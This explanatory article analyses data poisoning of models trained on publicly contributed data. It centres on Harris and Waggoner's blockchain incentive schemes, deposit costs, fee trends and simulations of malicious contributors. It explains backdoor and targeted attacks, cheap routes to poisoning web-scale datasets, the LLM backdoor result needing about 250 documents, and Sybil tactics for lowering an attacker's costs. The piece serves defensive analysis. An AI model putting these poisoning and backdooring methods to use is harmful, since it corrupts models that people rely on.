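# Submission costs, dataset size and model accuracy when some data contributors are malicious

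## Open data collection, malicious contributors and the quantities that matter

Data poisoning means submitting bad training examples to damage a machine-learning model or steer its output. It is possible wherever a model learns from data that strangers supply. The harm a poisoner can do on a given budget depends on the cost of each submission, the amount of honest data in the training set, and the number of input values the model uses for each example.

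### A film-review classifier that the public can correct

Supervised training uses examples that are already labelled with the right answer. To train software that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, for example, a developer needs reviews that are each labelled "positive" or "negative". The software cannot work on text directly, so the developer converts each review into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features. Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, trained such a classifier on reviews from the film site IMDB. They used 100 common words as features, giving each word a value of 1 if the review contained it and 0 if it did not.

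Their model, a perceptron, stores one number per word, called a weight. To classify a review, it adds up the weights of the words present and answers "positive" if the total is above a cut-off. Training goes through the labelled reviews one at a time and changes the weights only when the model's answer differs from the label. It then raises the weights of the words in that review if the label is positive and lowers them if it is negative. After enough reviews, "awful" has a low weight and "wonderful" a high one. The test accuracy is the proportion of correct answers the finished model gives on labelled reviews that the developer kept out of training.

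Harris and Waggoner, both at Microsoft Research, proposed putting such a model on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, where anyone can use the model for free and add labelled examples. According to the project's web page, Microsoft's *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain*, adding data costs a few cents plus a deposit, which contributors should get back if their data turns out to be good. A film fan who sees the model misread a sarcastic review can submit the correct label, which shifts the model's weights. Someone else can submit glowing reviews labelled "negative". One such submission changes a few weights slightly, but several hundred could make the model treat "wonderful" as a sign of a negative review.

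### Where strangers' data enters real systems

Email already has public correction tools of this sort, which let users mark a message as spam or not spam. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, describes spam groups that marked large amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the boundary of Google's filter.

Developers also crowdsource labels by paying online workers small sums to label data. Harris and Waggoner describe filtering out bad labels in this setting as a constant battle with spammers, who submit low-effort or nonsensical answers and still collect their pay.

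Chatbot developers also use preference ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will like, and then tune the chatbot to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model built on "Love Reactions", which users of the Meta AI chatbot give by holding a finger on a reply. The developers applied no major filtering to this data and kept adversarial examples in. They also used two other reward models, one trained on expert annotators' choices and one trained to penalise harmful replies. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that ratings from users "in the wild" could tilt a reward model towards a political entity or an unscientific view, whether the model is open or closed.

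The largest source of openly collected data is scraped web pages. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten datasets of image links and found that some of the linked domains had expired and were for sale. Whoever bought one could choose what later users of the dataset downloaded from it. They also found that Wikipedia's snapshots, which many developers train on, follow a predictable schedule, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot could survive in it even if moderators removed the edit from the live page minutes later. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

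The operator of a correction tool can charge for each submission, but someone who scrapes the web cannot. A poisoned sample then costs the attacker whatever it costs to buy a domain or edit a page.

### Mistaken data and malicious data

Honest people get labels wrong too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a 2021 paper, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, whose labels developers treat as correct. Some examples have no right label, such as Harris and Waggoner's "The movie is okay" when the only choices are "happy" and "sad".

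Mistakes of this kind tend to push the model's weights in different directions, so much of their effect cancels. For example, one contributor marks a good review as negative and another marks a bad one as positive. A malicious contributor picks the examples and labels so that every submission pushes the weights the same way. Carlini and colleagues write that large models withstand a great deal of random noise, but minuscule amounts of adversarial noise are enough to introduce targeted mistakes. If a system has worked well for years with 3% of its labels wrong by accident, that is therefore little evidence of how well it would work with 3% of its data from malicious contributors.

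A contributor's intent is hard to infer from a single submission. A crowdsourcing spammer, who wants the fee and does not care about the model, falls somewhere between honest and malicious. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, describes a clearer case, in which a group of extremists submitted pictures of wheeled portable ovens tagged as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

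### Three aims an attacker may have

An accuracy-lowering attack makes the model worse on ordinary inputs. A competitor might use one against the film-review classifier to drive away its users. A targeted attack changes the output on chosen inputs. For example, a studio might want the classifier to label reviews of one bad film as positive. A backdoor is behaviour, implanted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. If the trigger were a nonsense word, the classifier might label any review containing it as positive, however negative the review was.

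Much of the literature calls the first of these an availability or indiscriminate attack, and groups the other two as integrity attacks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) points out that a backdoor attack requires control over the inputs at the time of use as well as over training data, because someone has to put the trigger in those inputs. A targeted attack requires control over only the training data, so the studio doesn't have to write the reviews that the trained model will classify.

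One model can be vulnerable to attacks with more than one of these aims. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes email filter useless. They also used a more focused attack to stop victims from receiving specific emails.

### What test accuracy can and cannot reveal

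Developers usually judge a model by its test accuracy, which is a reasonable way to detect attacks that lower it. NIST notes that these attacks are usually detectable from standard performance measures because they cause a large drop. This check works only if contributors cannot also influence the test data.

For the other two aims it is close to useless, and Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured how close. They trained several simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 2,000 others. In one set of runs they gave a random selection of the training images wrong labels. In another they planted a backdoor, with a small white square in the corner of the image as its trigger. The figures for logistic regression, a model that, like the perceptron, works by weighing its features, were these:

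| Poison share of training data | Test accuracy, wrong labels | Test accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.05% | 90.05% | – |
| 5% | 87.65% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| 10% | 85.90% | 89.80% | 98.89% |
| 20% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |

The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. In Khan and Abusager's experiment with 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked on nearly every image that carried the trigger, and test accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. They could measure the success rate because they had planted the trigger, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot.

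This pattern has exceptions. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost only 0.75 percentage points of accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong, so an attack meant to lower accuracy may be hard to notice on some models because it has barely worked. On a harder set of clothing images, the backdoor at a 20% share lowered one linear model's accuracy by 3.3 points, which an attentive developer might notice.

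Targeted attacks can also leave test accuracy almost unchanged, because the test set may contain few or no examples of the target. If the studio's film accounts for five reviews in a test set of 2,000, getting all five wrong lowers test accuracy by at most a quarter of a percentage point. If none of its reviews are in the test set, accuracy does not change. Stable test accuracy is therefore evidence of an open system's safety only against attacks that lower accuracy.

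### From a budget to a count, and from a count to a share

Eight quantities are enough to describe the contest between an operator and an attacker.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| n | Clean count | Honest training examples |
| k | Poison count | Poisoned samples that reach training |
| ε | Poison share | Poisoned samples as a fraction of all training samples |
| d | Feature count | Input values the model reads for each example |
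| f | Fee | Charge per submission, never returned |
| s | Deposit | Money lodged with a submission, returned only if the data is later judged good |
| c | Cost per poisoned sample | The fee plus the expected loss of deposit |
| B | Budget | What the attacker is willing to lose |

(Harris and Waggoner use d for the deposit and B for a bounty, so their formulas need translating.)

The operator sets f and s. The attacker brings B. The expected loss of deposit is s multiplied by the chance that the system judges the sample bad, which means that a poisoned sample good enough to pass costs its author no more than the fee. The budget then fixes the count:

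k = B / c

and the count, set against the honest data, fixes the share:

ε = k / (n + k)

Suppose the fee is 10 cents, the deposit is $1, and the system catches nine in ten poisoned samples after they have entered training. The expected loss of deposit is 90 cents per poisoned sample, so the expected cost c, including the fee, is $1, and a budget of $500 buys 500 poisoned samples. These make up 5% of the training data if there are 9,500 honest reviews, and 0.5% if there are 99,500.

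The first equation uses the number of submissions, regardless of who sent them, because one person can run many accounts that look like separate contributors (Sybil identities), and a limit per account restricts only people who follow the rules. The equation also assumes that every submission the attacker pays for reaches training. A filter that removes half of them halves k, or doubles the price of each one that gets through.

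The same arithmetic applies to scraped data, although nobody set the prices deliberately. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 spent on lapsed domains could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of roughly 400 million captioned images. That is about 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. How alarming this sounds depends largely on whether one quotes the percentage or the number of images.

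The choice between them affects how the cost of an attack changes with dataset size. Suppose first that harm depends on the share of poisoned samples. To hold a share ε against n honest examples, the attacker needs k = εn / (1 − ε) poisoned samples, so the cost rises in proportion to n. Keeping 5% of the larger review dataset would take about 5,240 samples and cost as many dollars, where 500 had been enough before. An operator can therefore protect the model by collecting more data, since each honest contributor makes the attack more expensive.

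Suppose instead that harm depends on the number of poisoned samples, and that a fixed number is enough however much honest data surrounds them. The attacker's total cost is then c times that number, regardless of n. Adding honest data may therefore offer no protection. If a larger public dataset also provides more chances to submit data, growth may even help the attacker.

Experiments on a dataset of fixed size cannot distinguish these cases. Khan and Abusager always trained on 8,000 images, so count and share rose together, from 400 images at 5% to 800 at 10%. Separating them requires varying n while holding k fixed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They objected that earlier work on web-scale training had assumed an attacker with a fixed percentage of the data, which makes attacks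 on larger models look steadily less practical. In their own runs, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tried.

The answer may depend on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to make a model misread the word "wonderful" has to outweigh all the honest reviews that use it, and the number of those reviews grows with the dataset. If the attacker's trigger is a nonsense word, there are no honest reviews to outweigh, because honest reviewers never use it.

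## How fees and deposits make bad data expensive

An operator cannot choose an attacker's budget but can raise the price of each poisoned sample. A flat fee does this, but honest contributors pay it too. A deposit that is refunded for good data is more selective, but it works only if the system can tell good data from bad. That is difficult when the operator is asking the public for labels, because nobody has the correct answers to check them against.

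Harris and Waggoner proposed two ways around this. One uses the current model to judge each submission. In the other, a sponsor supplies test examples and pays for improvement on them. Both run as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. It cannot force anyone to pay a fine afterwards, so contributors must deposit the money before submitting data.

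### A deposit that depends on the current model

The operator starts with a model that already classifies most examples correctly. A contributor submits an example, a label and a deposit, and the contract immediately trains the model on the new example. After a waiting period, the contributor can ask for the deposit back. The contract then runs the current model on the same example. If the model gives the submitted label, the contract returns the whole deposit and adds one to the contributor's count of refunded samples. If the model gives a different label, the deposit stays in the contract, and other contributors can claim parts of it.

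Suppose someone labels a glowing film review "negative" and deposits $5. Other people then submit glowing reviews with the correct label, and by the end of the waiting period the model classifies the first review as positive. The $5 goes to contributors who have already received refunds. Forfeited deposits are the only income the scheme offers, so according to Microsoft, nobody profits if nobody submits bad data.

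Harris and Waggoner suggest waiting at least a week before refunding a deposit, so that other people have time to submit corrections. The right length depends on how much one sample changes the model. If a single sample changes it a lot, a malicious contributor could collect a refund before anyone has corrected the damage. If each sample changes it only slightly, the model may need many examples of a new slang word before it correctly classifies reviews containing that word, and the first honest contributors would lose their deposits if the wait were short. Harris (2020), in *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, used a one-day wait in his simulations and warned that badly chosen settings could make honest participants lose deposits.

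Harris and Waggoner propose making the deposit inversely proportional to the time since the last update. A deposit of $5 one hour after the last update would be $10 after half an hour and $60 after five minutes. This makes a burst of poisoned samples expensive, but an attacker who can wait avoids the higher deposit. A burst also raises the deposit for honest contributors, just when the model most needs their corrections.

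The rules for claiming rejected deposits are meant to stop an attacker from taking the money back through a second account. The claimant must be a different account from the one that submitted the data and must already have at least one refund. Each claimant's share of the deposit is then proportional to

refunds the claimant has received / refunds all contributors have received

An account with 50 of the system's 1,000 refunds can therefore claim about 25 cents of a rejected $5 deposit. Splitting those refunds among 50 Sybil identities would yield the same total, because the amount a person can claim depends on how much accepted data they have submitted across all their accounts.

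Some people will never claim, so Harris and Waggoner add later deadlines. After one, the creator of the contract can take whatever is left of a deposit, and after a second, which Harris set at nine days, anyone can. These deadlines keep money from getting stuck but weaken the protection against Sybil identities, because the remainder eventually goes to whoever asks first. An attacker who claims as soon as the second deadline passes could recover most of a forfeited deposit if the creator and the honest contributors are slow.

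### A bounty for improvement on hidden test data

The other scheme needs a sponsor, such as a company or university, which provides a bounty and a set of labelled test examples. Each contributor deposits one unit of currency and submits data without seeing most of the test set. When the collection period ends, the sponsor reveals the test set and the contract calculates how each contributor's data affected the model.

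It uses a loss function L, a measure of how badly a model does on the test set, between 0 and 1. The error rate will serve as an example. Each contributor receives their stake plus

L(h before) − L(h after)

where h before and h after are the model just before and just after training on that contributor's data. Suppose the starting model gets 20% of the test examples wrong. Ana's data lowers this to 18%, Ben's poisoned data raises it to 23%, and Chloe's lowers it to 17%. Ana gains 0.02 units, Ben loses 0.05 and Chloe gains 0.06. The total, 0.03, equals the overall fall in the error rate from 0.20 to 0.17, so the contract never owes more than the improvement it has obtained.

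For a bounty larger than one unit, the contract runs one round of the calculation per unit, and anyone whose balance has fallen below one unit drops out. With a bounty of ten units, Ben drops out after the first round. From then on the contract compares Chloe's model with Ana's, so Chloe earns 0.01 units a round. At the end Ana has gained 0.20 units, Chloe has gained 0.15, and Ben has lost 0.05. The contract has paid out 0.3 units of the bounty, and the other 9.7 stay locked permanently.

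Locking up most of the bounty removes a motive for the sponsor to cheat, because a sponsor who got the remainder back could save money by choosing a test set on which everybody's data appeared to fail. Harris and Waggoner also guard against a sponsor who secretly prepares a test set with wrong labels, joins anonymously with matching data, and collects both the bounty and the honest contributors' stakes. Before the contest, the sponsor must split the test set into 100 parts and publish a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the part. The contract then picks ten parts at random for the sponsor to reveal, and contributors can stay away if the labels are wrong.

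The scheme rewards good data well but punishes bad data lightly. Ben lost 5% of his stake, however large the bounty, because he dropped out before the later rounds. The loss from a longer attack is calculated the same way. If 500 poisoned samples in a row each raise the error rate a little, taking it from 15% to 50%, the attacker forfeits a total of 0.35 units, or $1.75 if a unit is $5, plus 500 transaction fees. The attacker would have to deposit $2,500 during the attack but would get nearly all of it back. Harris and Waggoner mention that the contract could allow larger stakes to cover more losses, though they doubt that contributors would benefit.

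### The cost of a wrong label

The deposit scheme is harsher, because a contributor whose label the model rejects can lose the whole deposit. Harris and Waggoner do not work out what this adds to the cost of a poisoned sample, but their rules imply a figure. Suppose there are two possible labels and the model has accuracy a when the contributor asks for a refund. The model rejects a wrong label whenever it classifies the example correctly, which happens with probability a. It rejects a correct label whenever it makes a mistake, with probability 1 − a. Adding the fee f and the expected loss of the deposit s gives

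cost of a wrong label = f + a × s

cost of a correct label = f + (1 − a) × s

With a fee of $0.40 and a deposit of $5, the results are these:

| Model accuracy | Cost of a wrong label | Cost of a correct label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $4.65 | $1.15 | $3.50 |
| 70% | $3.90 | $1.90 | $2.00 |
| 50% | $2.90 | $2.90 | $0.00 |
| 40% | $2.40 | $3.40 | −$1.00 |

The chance of catching a poisoned sample therefore equals the accuracy of the model the attacker is trying to ruin. Each percentage point of accuracy lost lowers the price of the next wrong label by 5 cents and raises the price of the next correct one by 5 cents. At 50% accuracy, the deposit no longer separates honest contributors from malicious ones, and below that it favours the attacker. Harris describes the start of this process, in which a malicious participant who has corrupted the model can report honest contributions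 as bad and claim some of their deposits. The participant's share is small while it has few refunds of its own.

These figures leave out anything a contributor earns from other people's deposits, which could turn the honest contributor's $1.15 into a profit. They also assume that contributors ask for a refund only once, when the wait ends, and that other people take any deposit that isn't refunded. Under Harris and Waggoner's rules, a contributor could ask again later if the model had changed and nobody had claimed the deposit.

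A more doubtful assumption is that the model is as accurate on submitted examples as on ordinary ones. An attacker can check the model's predictions and submit only examples it already gets wrong, with the same wrong labels. These samples will probably cost little more than the fee. They do no immediate harm to a perceptron, because they leave its weights unchanged. Harris also tested a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word occurs under each label. Every sample changes those counts, so a poisoned sample can be both cheap and harmful to this kind of model.

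Training on a sample can also make the model agree with it. The contract trains on a wrong label before the waiting period starts, and that update pushes the model towards predicting the same label for that example. Suppose this happens for 30% of the wrong labels the model would otherwise have rejected, and later submissions do not undo it. The chance of forfeiting the deposit on a wrong label then falls from 85% to 59.5%, and the cost of submitting one falls from $4.65 to about $3.38. A correct label also becomes cheaper, at about 93 cents, but the difference between the two shrinks from $3.50 to $2.45. The waiting period matters so much because only other people's corrections during it can push the model back.

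### Transaction fees in 2019, 2020 and 2026

The $0.40 fee in this calculation is close to what contributors would have paid in 2020 on Ethereum, the blockchain that Harris and Waggoner used. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and the sender pays the current price for each unit. People quote that price in gwei, which are billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. Both papers assumed a price of 4 gwei, which they called modest, and Harris valued an ether at $373.

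The table gives the costs for perceptrons. An update here means adding a sample whose label differs from the model's answer.

| Year and data | Features | Gas to deploy | Gas for one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, film reviews | 100 | 3,845,840 ($4.06) | 249,037 ($0.26) |
| 2020, fitness tracking | 9 | 8,977,816 ($13.39) | 227,047 ($0.34) |
| 2020, fake news | 1,000 | 30,967,145 ($46.20) | 263,517 ($0.39) |
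| 2020, film reviews | 1,000 | 30,875,193 ($46.07) | 332,927 ($0.50) |

Deployment costs from 2019 and 2020 are not comparable, since the 100-feature model of 2019 used less gas than the 9-feature model of 2020. In 2020, going from 9 features to 1,000 more than tripled the cost of deployment but raised the cost of an update by only 16% on the fake-news data and 47% on the film reviews.

Deployment is expensive because the contract has to store a weight for every feature. The extra 991 features in the fake-news model took about 22 million gas, or roughly 22,200 each. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* (2026) puts the cost of writing to one new storage slot at 22,100 gas, so the increase is about what we would expect from storing one more number per feature. An update only processes the words that appear in the submitted text. The fake-news samples contained 15 of these features and the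 film reviews 20, regardless of vocabulary size. An operator can therefore add features without making each submission much more expensive for honest contributors or attackers.

Asking for a refund also costs gas, which Harris measured at $0.21 for the fake-news perceptron. Honest contributors pay this more often than attackers because they more often have a refund to collect. At 85% accuracy, it would add about 18 cents to the average cost of a correct label and 3 cents to the average cost of a wrong one.

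Prices have since risen and fallen sharply. In March 2022, FXStreet's *Ethereum gas fees drop to lowest levels since August 2021* (2022) reported an average transaction cost of $11.14, down from as much as $55 in late 2021. It also reported a fee of $1.53 at a gas price of 30 gwei. If that fee was for a plain transfer of ether, which uses 21,000 gas, Harris's fake-news update would have cost about $19 at the same gas price.

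By 2026 the same update was far cheaper. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), on Ethereum's developer site, gave an average gas price near 0.5 gwei for April, with ether at about $2,350, so the update would have cost about 31 cents. CoinLab found a median of 0.062 gwei on 26 November, when ether stood at $1,692. At that price the update would have cost 2.8 cents and the whole deployment about $3.25. The operator would have to split that deployment into at least two transactions, because Ethereum has limited a single transaction to about 16.78 million gas since December 2025.

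BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum-Gebühren brechen ein* (2026) attributes the fall in fees to Ethereum doubling the amount of gas that fits in a block, between late 2024 and November 2025, while demand did not keep up. Fees can still jump without warning. On 29 October 2026, total daily fees briefly rose to $6.58 million with hardly any more transactions than usual.

An operator who relies on transaction fees alone has therefore lost most of their protection. Sending 500 samples would have cost an attacker about $195 at Harris's 2020 prices and about $14 in November 2026. The drop in fees matters much less with a $5 deposit. At 85% accuracy, lowering the fee from 40 cents to 2.8 cents reduces the cost of a wrong label from $4.65 to about $4.28.

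If the operator fixes the deposit in ether, its dollar value also changes with the price of ether. A deposit worth $5 at Harris's exchange rate would have been worth about $31 at the April 2026 rate. According to *Ether Kurs*, a German market report, ether had lost 42% of its value over the year by 2 December 2026, so a fixed deposit would have lost the same share of its dollar value.

An operator may also want to spare honest contributors the fee. Microsoft Research put the cost of an update at about $0.25 in July 2019. It planned to reimburse contributors at the reward stage or let a third party, such as a game maker, submit data and pay the fee for them. If only accepted data were reimbursed, attackers would still pay for most poisoned samples. A third party that paid for everyone would remove the fee for attackers too, unless it checked the data itself.

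### Judging each submission by its effect on accuracy

The deposit scheme checks whether the model agrees with a label, which is only indirect evidence that the label is useful. *Enhancing Web Spam Detection through a Blockchain-Enabled Crowdsourcing Mechanism* (Kader, Kang and Seneviratne, 2024) describes a scheme that measures usefulness directly. Contributors submit websites labelled as spam or not spam, together with a stake. The model runs outside the blockchain, which avoids most of the gas costs of training.

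For each submission, the system measures the current model's accuracy on a base dataset. It then trains a new model on the base dataset plus the new data and measures that model's accuracy on the same base dataset. The relative change is the submission's weight:

weight = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / old accuracy

If the weight is positive, the system adds the data to the training set and returns the contributor's stake plus a reward equal to the stake times the weight. If the weight is negative, the system discards the data and the contributor loses the whole stake. Each previously submitted data point in a batch cuts the weight by 10%, to discourage contributors from resubmitting examples that have already earned a reward.

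Under this design, unlike the deposit scheme, harmful data need never enter the model that people use. A small loss of accuracy also costs the contributor much more than it does under Harris and Waggoner's bounty. Suppose the model's accuracy is 83%, roughly the level in Kader and colleagues' simulation. A contributor who stakes $5 earns 5 cents for raising it to 83.83%, but loses the whole $5 for lowering it by any amount. Kader and colleagues acknowledge that this will happen to well-intentioned users too. A single website may not change the measured accuracy at all. The weight rule does not cover that case, but they write elsewhere that the contract keeps the stake when it pays no reward, so an honest contributor might lose $5 for a correct label.

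Testing on the base dataset is a more serious weakness. That dataset is also part of the training data, so the test partly measures how well the model has memorised old examples. Correct data about a new kind of spam, which the base dataset does not contain, is unlikely to improve the score and may lower it, while a backdoor can pass the test if its trigger never occurs in the base dataset. Harris and Waggoner's bounty uses a hidden test set, which avoids the memorisation problem but can miss a backdoor in the same way.

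*On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation*, by Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, applies a stricter test to updates for a model that detects thefts from financial smart contracts. The test accepts an update only if it improves at least one of four performance measures on a public test set and worsens none. The measures include recall (the share of real attacks that the model detects) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). Proposers whose updates fail lose their stake. In a stress test with malicious samples equal to half the training data, performance stayed steadier with this filter than with training on all the data. The filter also rejects honest data that doesn't help. The paper leaves the detection of latent backdoors to future work.

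### Objections and replies

Harris and Waggoner concede that a wealthy and determined attacker can corrupt the model, but argue that the payments should make this costly and unprofitable, and that transaction fees add to the cost. Those fees now add little, because the fee for an update has fallen to a few cents. Harris and Waggoner also note that users can go back to an earlier version of the model, because the blockchain keeps a full history, and that someone can salvage the good data afterwards. These measures limit the damage from an attack that lowers accuracy, provided that users keep their own test sets and notice the drop. They do little against a backdoor, which may not lower accuracy at all.

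Microsoft tells people who plan to submit bad data that they will lose a lot of money, and that others will notice the model's poor performance and stop contributing. But a competitor who wants to drive people away from the model would succeed if contributors left.

Deposits can also punish honest contributors whose data is ambiguous. Someone who labels "The movie is okay" as "happy" can't easily predict whether the model's output will match that label a week later. If a match is as likely as not, the expected cost is $2.90, two and a half times that of a clear review at 85% accuracy. Harris and Waggoner advise contributors to keep their data unambiguous. This is sensible for contributors, but it will leave the model with few examples of the borderline cases where more data would help most. It may also discourage honest people from contributing at all.

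The deposit scheme also gives contributors an incentive to submit only examples whose labels match the model's current predictions. This keeps their deposits fairly safe, but the model learns little. Harris and Waggoner reply that these contributors still pay transaction fees, and that the operator can reject data that is too similar to what the system already has.

The fees are a weak deterrent here, because each refund also entitles its owner to a larger share of other people's forfeited deposits. Submitting a sample that the model already agrees with and collecting the refund cost about 40 cents at the prices of 2019 and 2020, and would have cost about 3 cents in November 2026. An attacker could build up refunds in this way on one account and use them to reclaim deposits forfeited by another. If the attacker's accounts hold a share q of all refunds, the expected cost of a wrong label falls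 to

f + a × s × (1 − q)

With the original 40-cent fee and an 85% accurate model, an attacker who had half of all refunds would pay about $2.53 per wrong label instead of $4.65, plus the cost of acquiring those refunds. If honest contributors had 1,000 refunds, the attacker would need another 1,000, which would cost about $400 at the old prices or $33 at the new ones. Rejecting near-duplicates would make this harder, but only if the operator can recognise them when they come from many accounts and differ by a few words.

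## Simulating honest and malicious contributors

The costs so far are calculated for a fixed model accuracy. In a running system, poisoned samples lower the accuracy, which makes further poisoned samples cheaper to submit, while honest contributors' corrections raise it again. It is hard to work out by hand which group prevails over several months, so Harris and Waggoner wrote a program that simulates the submissions one at a time.

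### The 2019 run

The program combines a labelled dataset, a model, the deposit rules and simulated contributors, or agents, that follow simple instructions. In their published run, Harris and Waggoner used a perceptron with 1,000 common words as its features. They first trained it on 8% of the IMDB training reviews, or 2,000 of 25,000 according to Harris's *Decentralized & Collaborative AI Simulation* (2019), the notes that accompany the code.

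One honest agent and one malicious agent, each standing in for many people, then submitted the other 23,000 reviews. Under the deposit rules, they had to wait one simulated day for a refund, and after nine days anyone could take what was left of a deposit. The program tracked both agents' balances and the model's accuracy on a hidden test set.

The malicious agent was willing to spend about twice as much on deposits as the honest one and submitted about one sixth as often. Accuracy stayed around 79%. The honest agent made money, and the malicious agent lost money. The same perceptron scores 79.45% when trained on every review with the correct label, so the attack seems to have done little damage.

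### Three models and three kinds of data

In 2020, Harris reran the contest with three models on three datasets, training each model on 10% of the data before the agents began.

The naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature has occurred with each label and uses these counts to calculate the most probable label for a new example. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that the features are independent of one another.

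A nearest centroid classifier averages the feature values of the training examples with each label to get one point, called a centroid, per label. It gives a new example the label of the closest centroid.

The third model was the perceptron, which changes its weights only when its answer differs from the submitted label.

These models react differently to a single bad sample. If t examples have already gone into a centroid, the next one changes it as follows:

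new centroid = (t × old centroid + new example) / (t + 1)

The hundredth example therefore moves the centroid 1% of the way towards itself, and the ten-thousandth moves it 0.01% of the way. In their conference slides, Harris and Waggoner add that the contract should accept only normalised inputs, meaning inputs scaled to a standard size, so that nobody can move a centroid too far with one extreme example. The slides give this rule for the perceptron:

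new weights = old weights + learning rate × (submitted label − model's answer) × features

The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is constant, so a step is as large after 20,000 examples as after 20.

The datasets were these:

| Dataset | What the model decides | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Whether a news article is reliable | The 1,000 most frequent pairs of neighbouring words |
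| Activity, from the fitness service Endomondo | Whether someone was running or cycling | 9 values based on heart rate, speed and gender |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | The 1,000 most common words |

### The two agents

Harris gave the agents these settings:

| Setting | Honest agent | Malicious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average maximum deposit | 50 | 100 |
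| Standard deviation of the deposit | 10 | 3 |
| Average time between updates | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Chance of a wrong label | 0.01% | 100% |
| Chance of submitting | Accuracy plus 15 percentage points | 100% |

The malicious agent always submitted the opposite of the correct label. The required deposit falls as time passes, so after someone else's update, an agent willing to pay 100 has to wait half as long as one willing to pay 50.

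The honest agent was more careful with its money, waiting until the deposit was low and checking the model's recent accuracy on the test set before submitting. It always submitted when accuracy was 85% or higher, but did so only 85% of the time at 70% accuracy and 65% of the time at 50%. Harris reasoned that sensible people would stop paying deposits into a model that looked corrupt, because a corrupt model would probably reject their correct labels.

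### How much of the data was malicious

If both agents kept to their average intervals, the honest one submitted six samples an hour and the malicious one submitted one, so about 14% of submissions were malicious. At that rate, the agents would have taken about 134 simulated days to submit their 22,500 IMDB reviews, of which about 3,200 would have been poisoned. Including the 2,500 reviews from the initial training, the poisoned share would have been about 13%.

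The malicious share of one in seven is an estimate and could be too high or too low. The honest agent submitted less often when accuracy dropped. At 50% accuracy it would have averaged 3.9 submissions an hour, which would raise the malicious share to about one in five. High deposits would have reduced its submissions further.

Running out of money would have lowered the poison share, perhaps by a lot. On IMDB the malicious agent lost most or all of its 10,000 units. If it had lost 50 units on each wrong label, it would have run out after 200 submissions, a little over eight days into the simulation, and the final poison share would have been 0.8%. To make all 3,200 submissions, it could have lost only about 3 units on each. Whether this simulation shows that a model can withstand one bad submission in seven therefore depends on how long the attacker could afford to keep submitting.

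### Accuracy and balances

In all nine combinations of model and dataset the honest agent made a profit and the malicious agent lost money. The accuracy results varied more:

| Dataset | Accuracy during the simulation | Balances |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | The perceptron was the most accurate; naive Bayes rose above its baseline | The gap between the agents was widest with the perceptron |
| Activity | Naive Bayes and nearest centroid stayed close to their baselines; the perceptron dropped sharply several times and recovered | The malicious agent lost heavily with every model |
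| IMDB | All three models kept their accuracy; naive Bayes did best | The malicious agent lost most or all of its money |

The baseline is the accuracy a model reaches when it trains on all the data, such as 97.0% for naive Bayes on the activity data and 83.2% on IMDB. Harris calls it "ideal", but naive Bayes exceeded it on the fake-news data while a malicious agent was submitting wrong labels. The order of the samples, or chance, probably explains this better than the wrong labels do, and may change accuracy on that dataset about as much as they do. A run with the same samples in the same order and no malicious agent would give a better comparison.

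The balances rose and fell in a nine-day cycle. The malicious agent had received few refunds, so it could claim only a small part of the honest deposits it reported. The rest stayed in the contract until the ninth day, when either agent could take all of it. The honest agent profited mostly by collecting, under the same rules, deposits that the malicious agent had forfeited.

### Why the perceptron kept collapsing and recovering

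Harris suggests that the perceptron did poorly on the activity data because its weights change only when its prediction differs from the label, so it may have gained less reinforcement from correct data than the other models did. The agents' intervals allow a rough check of this idea. At 95% accuracy, the perceptron's weights stay the same for 95% of correct labels but change for 95% of flipped ones.

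| Accuracy | Updates per hour from correct labels | Updates per hour from wrong labels | Share of updates from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.30 | 0.95 | 76% |
| 80% | 1.14 | 0.80 | 41% |
| 60% | 1.80 | 0.60 | 25% |

(The honest agent submits in 95% of cases at 80% accuracy and in 75% at 60%. The table assumes that the malicious agent still has money.)

An attacker who supplies a seventh of the data therefore causes about three quarters of the updates to a very accurate perceptron. As the perceptron's accuracy falls, it misclassifies more honest samples and updates on them, so the attacker's share of the updates shrinks. This fits the pattern of sudden drops in accuracy followed by recoveries. Naive Bayes and nearest centroid update on every sample, so the same attacker causes a seventh of their updates, however accurate they are.

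The recoveries are less reassuring than they look on a graph that ends with good accuracy. People who used the classifier during a collapse got bad answers, and deposits due for refund at that time were more likely to go to the wrong person.

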